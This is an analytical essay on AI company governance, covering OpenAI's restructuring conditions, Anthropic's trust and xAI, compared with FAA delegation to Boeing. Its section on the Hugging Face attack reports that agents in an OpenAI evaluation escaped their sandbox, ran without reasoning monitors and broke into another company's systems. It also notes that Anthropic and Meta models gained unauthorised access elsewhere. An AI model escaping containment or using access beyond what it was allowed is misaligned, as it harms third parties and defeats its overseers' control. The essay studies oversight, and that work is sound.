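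The FAA withdrew some of Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates and later returned part of it. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular aircraft matches the approved design and is fit to fly. The crashes involved a different power, design approval, which settles whether a type of aircraft is safe, but the authority to issue certificates received more attention.

In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787, which had manufacturing defects. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. This is a sensible way to restore trust because the FAA still inspects aircraft from the same production line and can compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's inspectors.

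A December 2020 law tightened design approval. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it at the large manufacturers and give them advisers from its own staff. Companies may not interfere with these employees' work. For the most critical systems, the FAA may not delegate findings until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react, which is where the certification of MCAS went wrong. The law left delegation in place, and in 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authority for three years.

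These reforms did not restore close supervision everywhere. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it in place. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told the Senate that June that the agency had been too hands-off, relying too much on audits of paperwork and too little on inspections. The FAA limited Boeing's production and, more than five years after the first crash, put more inspectors in its factories to rely less on the company's own account of its work.

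### Safeguards

A regulator should guard against gaming by doing some of the measuring itself and limiting what a firm can gain from its own measurements. The AI equivalent of the Basel floor would be a core set of safety tests that every developer must pass, however good its own tests or its board. The regulator should choose some of these tests after the developer has finished the model, so that the developer can't train for them. It should also check whether the gap between reported and independently measured risk is widest where a developer has most to gain, as it was for firms in the German data. With five developers, such a pattern would not prove anything, but the regulator could use it to decide where to look first.

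Because a structure can exist only on paper, a firm should have to show that its structure has changed decisions, just as a convicted company must supply the evidence for its sentencing discount. For a body like OpenAI's safety committee, a regulator could ask which releases the committee had delayed or altered, when it received the test results, and what happened when managers disagreed with it. A record with no objections would be hard to interpret, since the committee might be weak or the managers might already be careful. A company could also game a count of objections by having its committee delay a few unimportant products. Interviews with committee members and the staff who brief them would be harder to fake than a count.

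Neither of these safeguards would prevent false reassurance, which can occur even when a firm's record is accurate and its board does its job. The regulator has to limit its own freedom to stop checking. It could set a minimum amount of testing that its staff must do on every developer's models, and decide for itself which parts of a review are too important to delegate. Employees who do the delegated work need a way to contact the regulator directly, so that a warning like the one raised inside Boeing in 2016 reaches someone outside the company.

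Such a minimum would use up much of the saving that makes relief attractive to a regulator with few experts. But an AI regulator would need it more than the FAA did. The FAA had decades of engineering knowledge, which it let decline before the 737 MAX. A new agency that left oversight of the most capable models to their developers from the start would never build up such knowledge.

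## OpenAI: a restructuring allowed on governance conditions

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a PBC. In return, OpenAI accepted conditions on who controls the business and how it makes decisions about safety. This is the nearest thing AI has had to a test of regulatory relief conditioned on governance, because public officials gave a developer something it badly wanted in exchange for commitments about its structure.

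The two attorneys general did not give OpenAI relief from safety rules, though. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. They had to decide whether the restructuring treated the charity fairly or handed its assets and control to investors. They gave up only their objection on that question. OpenAI still had to obey every safety and consumer protection law that applied to it before, and California expressly reserved all its rights in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

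### A board that used its power

The attorneys general already had reason to doubt that formal power over OpenAI was enough to control it. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote on the decision, but most of the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he returned within a week. An agreement with the states could settle who may dismiss a director, but the attorneys general cannot order engineers to stay.

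### What the states obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let the PBC run the business and confine the nonprofit to charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Under pressure from both attorneys general, it dropped that plan in 2025 and kept the nonprofit in control. The table draws on the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work.

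| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Direct management | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors, approves safety and security decisions |
| Decisions in which the mission comes before profit | All | None | Safety and security only |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

The states therefore preserved part of OpenAI's existing structure. The nonprofit ended up with less control than it had before, but far more than OpenAI had proposed.

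Only the OpenAI Foundation, through its Class N shares, can appoint the PBC's directors, but Not For Private Gain points out that shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to shares, the other shareholders would at first have needed about nine-tenths of their combined votes to reach two-thirds without the Foundation's 26 percent. The fraction they need falls as OpenAI issues new shares to other people. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15 percent, they would need just under four-fifths.

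On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than ordinary PBC law, which lets the board decide how to weigh the various interests, as The Fletcher School notes. But the condition is only as protective as the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. A director who believes that a quick release will benefit humanity can approve it without considering profit. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security.

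The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can halt a release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. OpenAI also had to give the committee a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. The chair must be a nonprofit director who doesn't sit on the PBC's board. Zico Kolter, the first chair under the agreement, may attend all PBC board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

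The other main conditions concern independence and information:

- Within a year, at least one more director had to sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least annually.
- Senior PBC staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in its Class N rights.

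Notice gives California time to object but no power to veto. The state can, however, take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. So someone outside the company can enforce these promises, which is rare among the structures AI developers have adopted. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions and explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity".

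### The first year

The best public evidence that the committee affects decisions is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging in a review of OpenAI's compliance.

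The delays show that the committee uses its powers, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, or when and why. The committee has had its main powers since September 2024, so the two states' conditions may not have caused the delays. Managers' lack of pushback could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has never asked for a delay that hurt the business much.

The committee's members are all part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The nonprofit had hired people to run its grant programmes but had not appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The OpenAI Foundation's website also describes its work as three priority programmes, including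 life sciences and AI resilience.

PBC employees may well brief the committee and do research for it, but people whose careers depend on the PBC are a poor source of independent advice about it. The agreement should not leave the Foundation short of staff, because it requires the PBC to supply the people and services the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

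When the coalition finished its review, Kolter was still the only director who served solely on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined that board and the committee on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsh assessment from critics a year after the agreement, accepts that his appointment met the condition about six weeks before the deadline. It also notes that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. To remove a PBC director, Kolter and Christiano would need at least four of those nine to vote against a colleague on their other board.

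The overlap's one advantage is that directors who sit on both boards know the business well. But the Foundation's power to dismiss the PBC's directors is hard to take seriously when most of the people who hold it also sit on the PBC's board.

If OpenAI appointed Christiano for public relations, as the critics suggest, it made an odd choice, because a company looking for a quiet director would hardly have picked him. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 15 percent over three years. He also writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

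OpenAI had not published its first annual mission report by the September review. The coalition wanted the report to explain when the committee had used its powers, what staff it had and how it learned of safety incidents. Without those details, outsiders can't tell what the directors do.

OpenAI was also slow to update its own procedures to reflect the agreement. As of September 2026, it had last updated its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs when a model is safe to release, in April 2025. An employee who read it would not have learned that OpenAI now consisted of two entities, or that the committee could stop a release.

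### The attack on Hugging Face

The arrangement faced its hardest test in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

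OpenAI's staff made several important decisions before the attack. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, which the company patched before resuming the tests three days later. It also ran these evaluations without the monitoring software that reads models' reasoning. The agreement was supposed to put the mission first in decisions like these, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about any of them before the attack.

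The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack, because the agents were running on models still in testing. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, but its directors can use it only if someone tells them what is happening in the laboratory. There is an obvious point to stop and ask for approval before a release, but not when an engineer restarts a test. The committee depended on OpenAI's staff to recognise the danger and report it, much as the FAA had depended on Boeing's staff to tell it about MCAS.

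OpenAI called the incident a potential "warning shot" and said the committee would oversee its investigation. In August it promised new safeguards and an update to the Preparedness Framework, and slowed some of its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, as ABC News reported the same day in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The defendants are the Foundation and the PBC. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that the attack was foreseeable and blames a culture that put growth and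 speed ahead of safety.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI then answered subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet tested any of these allegations.

The first ABC News report included no response from OpenAI. The company had said earlier that it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. It presented the incident as a warning about the dangers of advanced AI, whereas California describes it as an ordinary failure to take care. On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessments are a check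 on conduct, and a developer with any corporate structure could submit to them.

In their case against OpenAI, California's lawyers quote a warning about loss of control and attribute it to current and former OpenAI employees. Its wording is identical to a sentence in the statement that Christiano, a member of OpenAI's safety committee, made on joining the board.

In October 2025 Bonta announced that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Thirteen months later he sued OpenAI, accusing it of not prioritizing safety. The statutes on the complaint's first page are California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could also have used against Google or Meta, so he does not appear to have based the suit on the agreement.

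The conditions may still have had some value. It is easier to prove that a company's agents attacked someone than that a director secretly thought about profit, so a state that could bring either claim might well choose the ordinary one, about the attack. But if Bonta's account of the subpoenas is right, a year of promised quarterly meetings had not given his office the information it needed.

### The case and the four premises

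There is little evidence that OpenAI's structure made it safer. The committee's delays suggest some extra care over releases, but the structure did not prevent an attack that Not For Private Gain considers the most serious of several similar incidents. Models from Anthropic, which has a trust, and Meta, which has neither a trust nor a controlling nonprofit like OpenAI's, also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Three companies are too few to rank the structures, and their tests may not have been equally dangerous.

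*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately choose money over mission when the two conflict. OpenAI's record doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the committee did delay some models. But to refute it, OpenAI would have to show that it lost something substantial through a delay.

Verification worked best for the conditions that anyone could look up. The coalition's September review covered 20 commitments and classified them as follows.

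| Finding | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Partial, uncertain or not yet due | 4 |

The five confirmed commitments include keeping the headquarters in California, publishing OpenAI's charter, and letting the committee halt releases. The three doubtful ones are the duty to consider only the mission, the supply of staff and resources to the nonprofit, and the independence of the PBC's directors. The last is doubtful partly because the PBC's board decides which of its own members are independent. The coalition presumed that OpenAI was complying with eight others, mainly because it saw no sign of a breach.

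A regulator can see more than a campaign group can. For example, OpenAI had to send California a contract the public has never seen, which sets out the committee's approval right. But the contract can't show whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in June. Christiano himself wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is an argument for basing any regulatory relief on conduct.

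It is hard to tell from OpenAI's case whether a reward leads companies to adopt a structure sincerely, because OpenAI already had a stronger structure and wanted to weaken it. The states had a powerful inducement, since half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring. A successful objection could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion. Spence's separating condition fails when the reward is that large, because a careless company would accept the same conditions to get it. OpenAI's consent is therefore weak evidence of how much it cared about safety.

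The inducement worked much better at preserving a commitment, since without it the nonprofit would probably have lost control of the business. But the states could withhold their consent only once. The restructuring is complete, and in June 2026 OpenAI took a first step towards selling shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). If OpenAI breaks a condition now, the attorneys general have to persuade it or sue. The states could withhold consent only because OpenAI was a charity, so neither could have demanded a safety committee from Google or Meta on the same grounds.

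OpenAI's new structure did not bring it lighter scrutiny, so the case cannot show whether a better structure would justify it. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) covered a September complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which argued that OpenAI may have broken that law by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. A month later the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

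Suppose that in October 2025 California had instead rewarded OpenAI's structure by reviewing its safety tests less often, as in McDonnell and Rozenshtein's main example. OpenAI would have looked like an excellent candidate because a nonprofit controlled it, its directors had to put the mission first on safety, and a committee could halt releases. Nine months later, its agents attacked another company. California had no programme of regular reviews to relax, and such reviews might have missed the problem too. But less frequent reviews would have reduced the state's chance of finding the problem while the company's own staff were overlooking it.

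No comparison company had the same models and a different board that year. If the committee prevented a worse accident by delaying a release, people outside OpenAI may never hear of it. The failures may also be due to this particular design, in which most of the overseers sit on the board they oversee. A committee with its own staff and no shared directors might have learned about the suspicious activity in June, or it might have been just as dependent on what engineers chose to report.

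## Anthropic's trust and the durability of company commitments

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board. It has up to five trustees, who have no stake in the company and are separate from its directors, whereas nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board that the nonprofit oversees. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public and gave its founders a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote, so the trust now shares control with them.

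### How the trust works

The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a goal instead of beneficiaries. It shares the company's goal of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust holds a single Class T share. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trustees cannot sell this share and have no financial stake in it. The share lets them elect and remove directors. Anthropic phased this power in, starting with one director out of five in 2023. According to Zinner, the trustees gained the right to elect four out of seven in February 2026.

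Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they fill vacancies by majority vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four in office in October, when one seat was empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
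- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it said that trustees hold no equity in the company, so they lose no money if a cautious decision lowers the share price.

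The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information. It must also warn the trust before taking certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that under the company's charter before the offering, these steps included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The right to ask is less useful when the trustees don't know that anything is wrong. OpenAI's staff dismissed warning signs in June 2026, for example, and a trustee there with the same rights would have had to hear about those signs before knowing to ask about them.

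According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. If they object to a release, they can advise against it or replace directors with new ones, who can then overrule the managers. Anthropic seems to have intended this limit, since it said in 2023 that it expected the trust to deal mainly with long-range issues, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks.

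### Three seats and a shared one

The trust elects four of the seven directors, but it can fill only three of those seats on its own. It nominates the fourth director, and Ortutay reports that appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, in which the founders have a majority.

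So neither side can install a board majority without the other. If the trustees want to stop a release and the founders want to go ahead, the trustees can replace three directors overnight, and the founders can count on three others. The outcome then depends on a director whom both sides once accepted, and who might well side with the trustees. But the law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

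An empty board seat weakens the trust further. Jay Kreps, one of the directors the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trustees still had not replaced him as of early October. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break most ties. The trust was entitled to a majority but went almost five months without one because the trustees had not filled the seat.

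### What the founders gained

The offering left Anthropic with five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
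| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects most of the board | No |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out these rights. The founders' percentage stays the same however many new shares the company issues. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake in Anthropic, and they will keep control of the vote afterward.

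Lichtenberg describes two limits on the Class F share. It disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. And if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose the founders can't reach a majority on electing a director who wants to slow down releases, and the Class A votes go 60 to 40 against that director. The founders' votes then split the same way, so the ordinary shareholders have in effect decided. If the founders couldn't agree on how much profit to give up for safety, investors would therefore decide.

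The Class T share has no expiry date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. For now, Anthropic's caution depends at least as much on the seven founders' continued interest in safety as on the trust.

### Who can overrule the trustees

In 2023 the trust's designers described three ways to change it. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" because the trust was an experiment that might go wrong. The required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, an earlier charter eventually required 85 percent of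 the voting power, or a separate route through the founders' shares.

However, the amended charter that loops read in October 2026 gave shareholders no way to override the trust. They could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only if the trust consented. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still called the trust opaque.

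Anthropic published the agreement four days later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among the 33 exhibits to the registration statement. Anyone can now read the rules that in 2023 were available only in summaries by the company and its lawyers.

Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the registration statement that the founders and employees together can override the trust. The employees' votes presumably come from their Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described before the filing as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. So loops was right that the October charter did not contain the full arrangement, and the 2023 account is out of date about whose votes matter most.

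The founders' new share would have given them more power over overrides even under the old rule. With 50.1 percent of the vote, they can block any override that needs a supermajority of all votes. To pass one at the old 85 percent threshold, they would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes. They own some Class A shares, and Rijo reports that Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

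In 2023, OpenAI employees defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote instead, and Rijo notes that they lose their voting stock if they join a rival. But the trust exists because people with a financial stake in a company may judge its risks badly, and the founders and many employees have such a stake. If founders and employees can together overrule the trustees, the trust is a strong check on outside investors but a weaker one on the people who build the models.

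### Why the trust might still hold

A right to elect directors is harder to ignore than a promise. Ortutay recalls that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto was not legally binding, and critics later accused the company of abandoning it. Anthropic's trustees can replace three directors without having to give a reason or persuade a court that the company has neglected humanity.

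The arrangement also keeps the largest outside investors away from the board. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent after the offering, before a small dilution, but neither can vote those shares in a general election of directors. Both still have influence through contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose funding from Google as well as revenue from customers if it delays a release. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

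Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the structure also takes the agreement of several groups. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance. An executive who wanted to get rid of the trust would have to win over colleagues in public, and people who join the company often care about safety. That might deter an attempt even if the votes were available.

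Some critics think such arrangements constrain companies too much. In Fortune (2026), the legal scholar Jesse Fried objects to the independent board that the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept after Unilever bought it. Fried says the board's members could damage Unilever as much as they liked, and Unilever could not easily remove them. An override answers this objection, but making bad trustees easier to remove also makes it easier to remove trustees who are merely inconvenient.

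### Where it is weak

Anthropic has always had a say in who oversees it. Its board chose the first trustees, and later trustees have had to consult the company before appointing anyone. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the company's involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Turnover since 2023 has reduced the concern about independence, since only one of the board's original choices remains. But their replacements are mostly experts in fields other than AI safety. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body, which seems fair given the careers of the four trustees in office. A former central banker can recognise an evasive executive, but may have trouble judging whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

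The trustees must also decide what benefits humanity, and almost any decision could qualify. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress towards five goals it defined itself, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and spreading AI's benefits to everyone. Delaying a powerful model might serve the first goal and hold back the second, so a director could cite the report in favour of either choice. The report ends with comments from the trust, where the trustees can disagree publicly. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

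No published rule clearly requires managers to take a dangerous release to the board. When Stokel-Walker asked who has the final say over such a model, Frazier reported seeing no "explicit mandate" that the board should decide. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly, although it has shared directors. Anthropic's trustees would have to find out about the release, persuade or replace directors, and then rely on the board to step in, perhaps after customers already had the model.

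These weaknesses count against using the trust as a basis for lighter regulation, but they don't show that Anthropic is careless. Its managers may send every difficult release to the board even though no rule requires it. But a regulator that reviewed Anthropic's safety tests less often because of the trust would be relying on those managers' habits, which can change without a charter amendment.

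### The status that xAI dropped

xAI had much less to undo when it gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2024. The status gave its directors a duty but gave no independent body the right to choose them.

xAI's change of legal form does not show that it became less safe, since its earlier status had probably constrained it very little. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI was still claiming that status in court a year later, but the company's lawyers may not have known about the change. That explanation is hardly more reassuring for a regulator, because an official who checked a company's legal form only once would be no better informed than those lawyers.

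If a state had offered regulatory relief to benefit corporations in 2023 and asked for proof of that status only when a company applied, xAI would have qualified that April. It could have kept the relief long after it dropped the status, and it would have had a reason not to disclose the change.

Anthropic would now find it harder to hide such a change. A listed American company must generally report a charter amendment within four business days. xAI did not have this duty in 2024 because it was private. But the reporting rule alone does not cover changes to a trust agreement, and a regulator has no chance to object to a change that is reported only after it is made.

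### Relief that ends with the structure

Relief should therefore last only as long as the structure that earned it, and the company should have to give notice before it changes anything relevant. OpenAI's agreement with California already requires 21 days' notice of some changes. An AI regulator could go further and automatically suspend the relief from the day a change takes effect until officials have reviewed the new arrangement. This would give the company a reason to explain the change promptly. The penalty for hiding a change should exceed the value of the relief over the time it lasted.

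The rule would have to name the rights that matter, because control can shift while a company keeps the same label. Anthropic was a PBC with a trust throughout 2026, but that year the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, lost a director, and came to share power with a founders' share that outvotes all other shareholders. A regulator checking only for "a PBC whose trust elects most directors" would have missed the later changes.

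At a company like Anthropic, notice should cover at least:

- amendments to the charter, the trust agreement or the founders' agreement
- any new requirement for someone else's consent to the trust's choices
- a director's or trustee's seat that stays empty beyond a fixed period
- the end of the founders' special share, or a deadlock over how to vote it

Automatic suspension would sometimes penalize companies for improving their governance. If Anthropic gave the trust full control of its fourth seat, the company would lose its regulatory relief while officials reviewed the amendment, so it might delay the change. A short review deadline would limit this problem, and five developers would not produce many amendments. Changes that nobody has to file are harder to address, such as when a trustee stops asking questions or a chief executive stops sending releases to the board.

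## Which structural features can be verified

A company can have an independent trust and a safety committee that never meets, so a regulator that wanted to reward safety-oriented structures would have to check each feature separately. For each one, it could ask four questions:

1. Does the feature exist in a binding document?
2. Can the people it restrains remove it?
3. Has anyone used it, or does it at least have the staff and information it would need?
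4. Does it change outcomes?

A lawyer can answer the questions about documents and removal by reading a company's charter, contracts and share register. The questions about use and outcomes require an inspector who can read minutes, interview staff and compare the dates of test results with release dates.

Even checking what a company's governing documents say requires reading the documents themselves, not a summary. In October 2026, days before Anthropic published its trust agreement, Bilanz reported that the trust could block important company decisions. The venture capital firm Variant concluded in its essay *AI Governance* that the trust appeared to have no right to block a model release or a transaction. A regulator couldn't grant relief for the trust's powers without knowing which account was right.

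The table shows the answers a regulator could usually expect for nine features.

| Feature | In a binding document? | Can those it restrains remove it? | Used, or usable? | Changes outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBC purpose clause | Yes, the charter | Often, by a simple majority of shareholders | Directors can cite it for almost any decision | Nearly impossible to show |
| Power to elect directors | Yes, the charter | Not easily, if a separate class of shares must consent | Appointments and vacancies are visible | Hard to show without minutes |
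| Financially disinterested overseers | Sometimes, a trust agreement | Yes, if managers help choose them | Overseers can declare their holdings | Only indirectly |
| Safety committee that can halt a release | Sometimes, a charter or contract | Yes, if managers' allies can replace its members | Minutes and dates show it | Delayed or altered releases show it |
| Budget and staff for that committee | Rarely | Yes, in the next budget, unless the funds are protected | Payroll and workload show it | Problems that the staff found show it |
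| Protected reporting channels | Company policy, and some state laws | They can rewrite the policy but not the law | Report numbers and staff surveys show it | Problems fixed after a report show it |
| Executive pay tied to safety | Employment contracts | Yes, if a friendly board resets the targets | Past payouts show it | Hard to show |
| Government observer on the board | An agreement with the government | No, if the government must consent | The observer knows | Hard to show |
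| Advance notice of amendments | An agreement or a statute | No, if the government must consent | Public filings reveal missing notices | It protects other features but not safety directly |

### A purpose clause and who can enforce it

A PBC's purpose clause is the easiest of these features to find. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. A regulator could confirm this in a minute but would learn little about how the directors behave.

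Under the same statute, the public can't enforce the benefit. Directors must balance the benefit against other interests, but this requirement creates no duty to the people the company affects. A family harmed by a dangerous model could not sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, though it might still sue the company over the harm.

Only shareholders who own enough shares, individually or together, can sue over the balance. At a private company, they need 2 percent of the shares. Variant values the OpenAI Foundation's stake, which was 26 percent at the restructuring, at about $130 billion, so 2 percent of the business would be worth about $10 billion. At a listed company, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares.

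A group of worried citizens could pool its money and buy that many. But it would also have to meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf, and the directors would have an easy test to pass. Under the Delaware Code, a decision about the balance is acceptable if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict of interest in such decisions.

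If a director with $50 million in shares reads a worrying test report, discusses it with the staff and votes to release the model anyway, plaintiffs challenging the vote would have to show that no sensible person could have voted that way, not just that most people would have waited. According to Variant, no court has yet held a company to its public benefit. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI failed in 2026 because he brought it too late, so the court never ruled on whether the company's mission was enforceable.

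The reporting rules don't fill the gap. At least every two years, a Delaware PBC must give its shareholders a statement covering the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the facts under those standards, and its assessment of the company's success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it. A board can therefore choose goals it expects to meet, and the company may release several generations of models between statements. Variant cites studies that found benefit corporations' reporting inconsistent and often missing, and says xAI never published the reports its former status required.

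A regulator giving weight to the public-benefit clause would ask for board minutes of decisions in which the benefit outweighed profit, and whether the purpose is specific enough that a company could fail to meet it. The egg producer Vital Farms lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits, which no court could measure. Variant suggests that an AI developer could instead commit in its charter to deploy frontier models only after a named safety evaluation. A regulator could check that commitment, but mainly because it is a rule about conduct.

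The clause is also easy to remove. Variant cites a 2024 study by the legal scholar Jens Dammann of all 19 PBCs then trading on US markets. Only four required a supermajority vote to weaken their public benefit, although 13 of the other 15 required one to change other parts of their charters. Even a supermajority rule may not be enough. A Delaware court let the advertising company The Trade Desk move its incorporation to Nevada with a simple majority vote because its two-thirds rule did not mention such a move. A regulator should therefore check whether the protection covers mergers and moves to another state as well as amendments.

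The clause can still be useful to directors. Ortutay quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who argues that Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. A PBC's directors could have considered more than the price, but the clause gives that freedom even to directors who don't intend to use it.

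### Choosing directors and overseers

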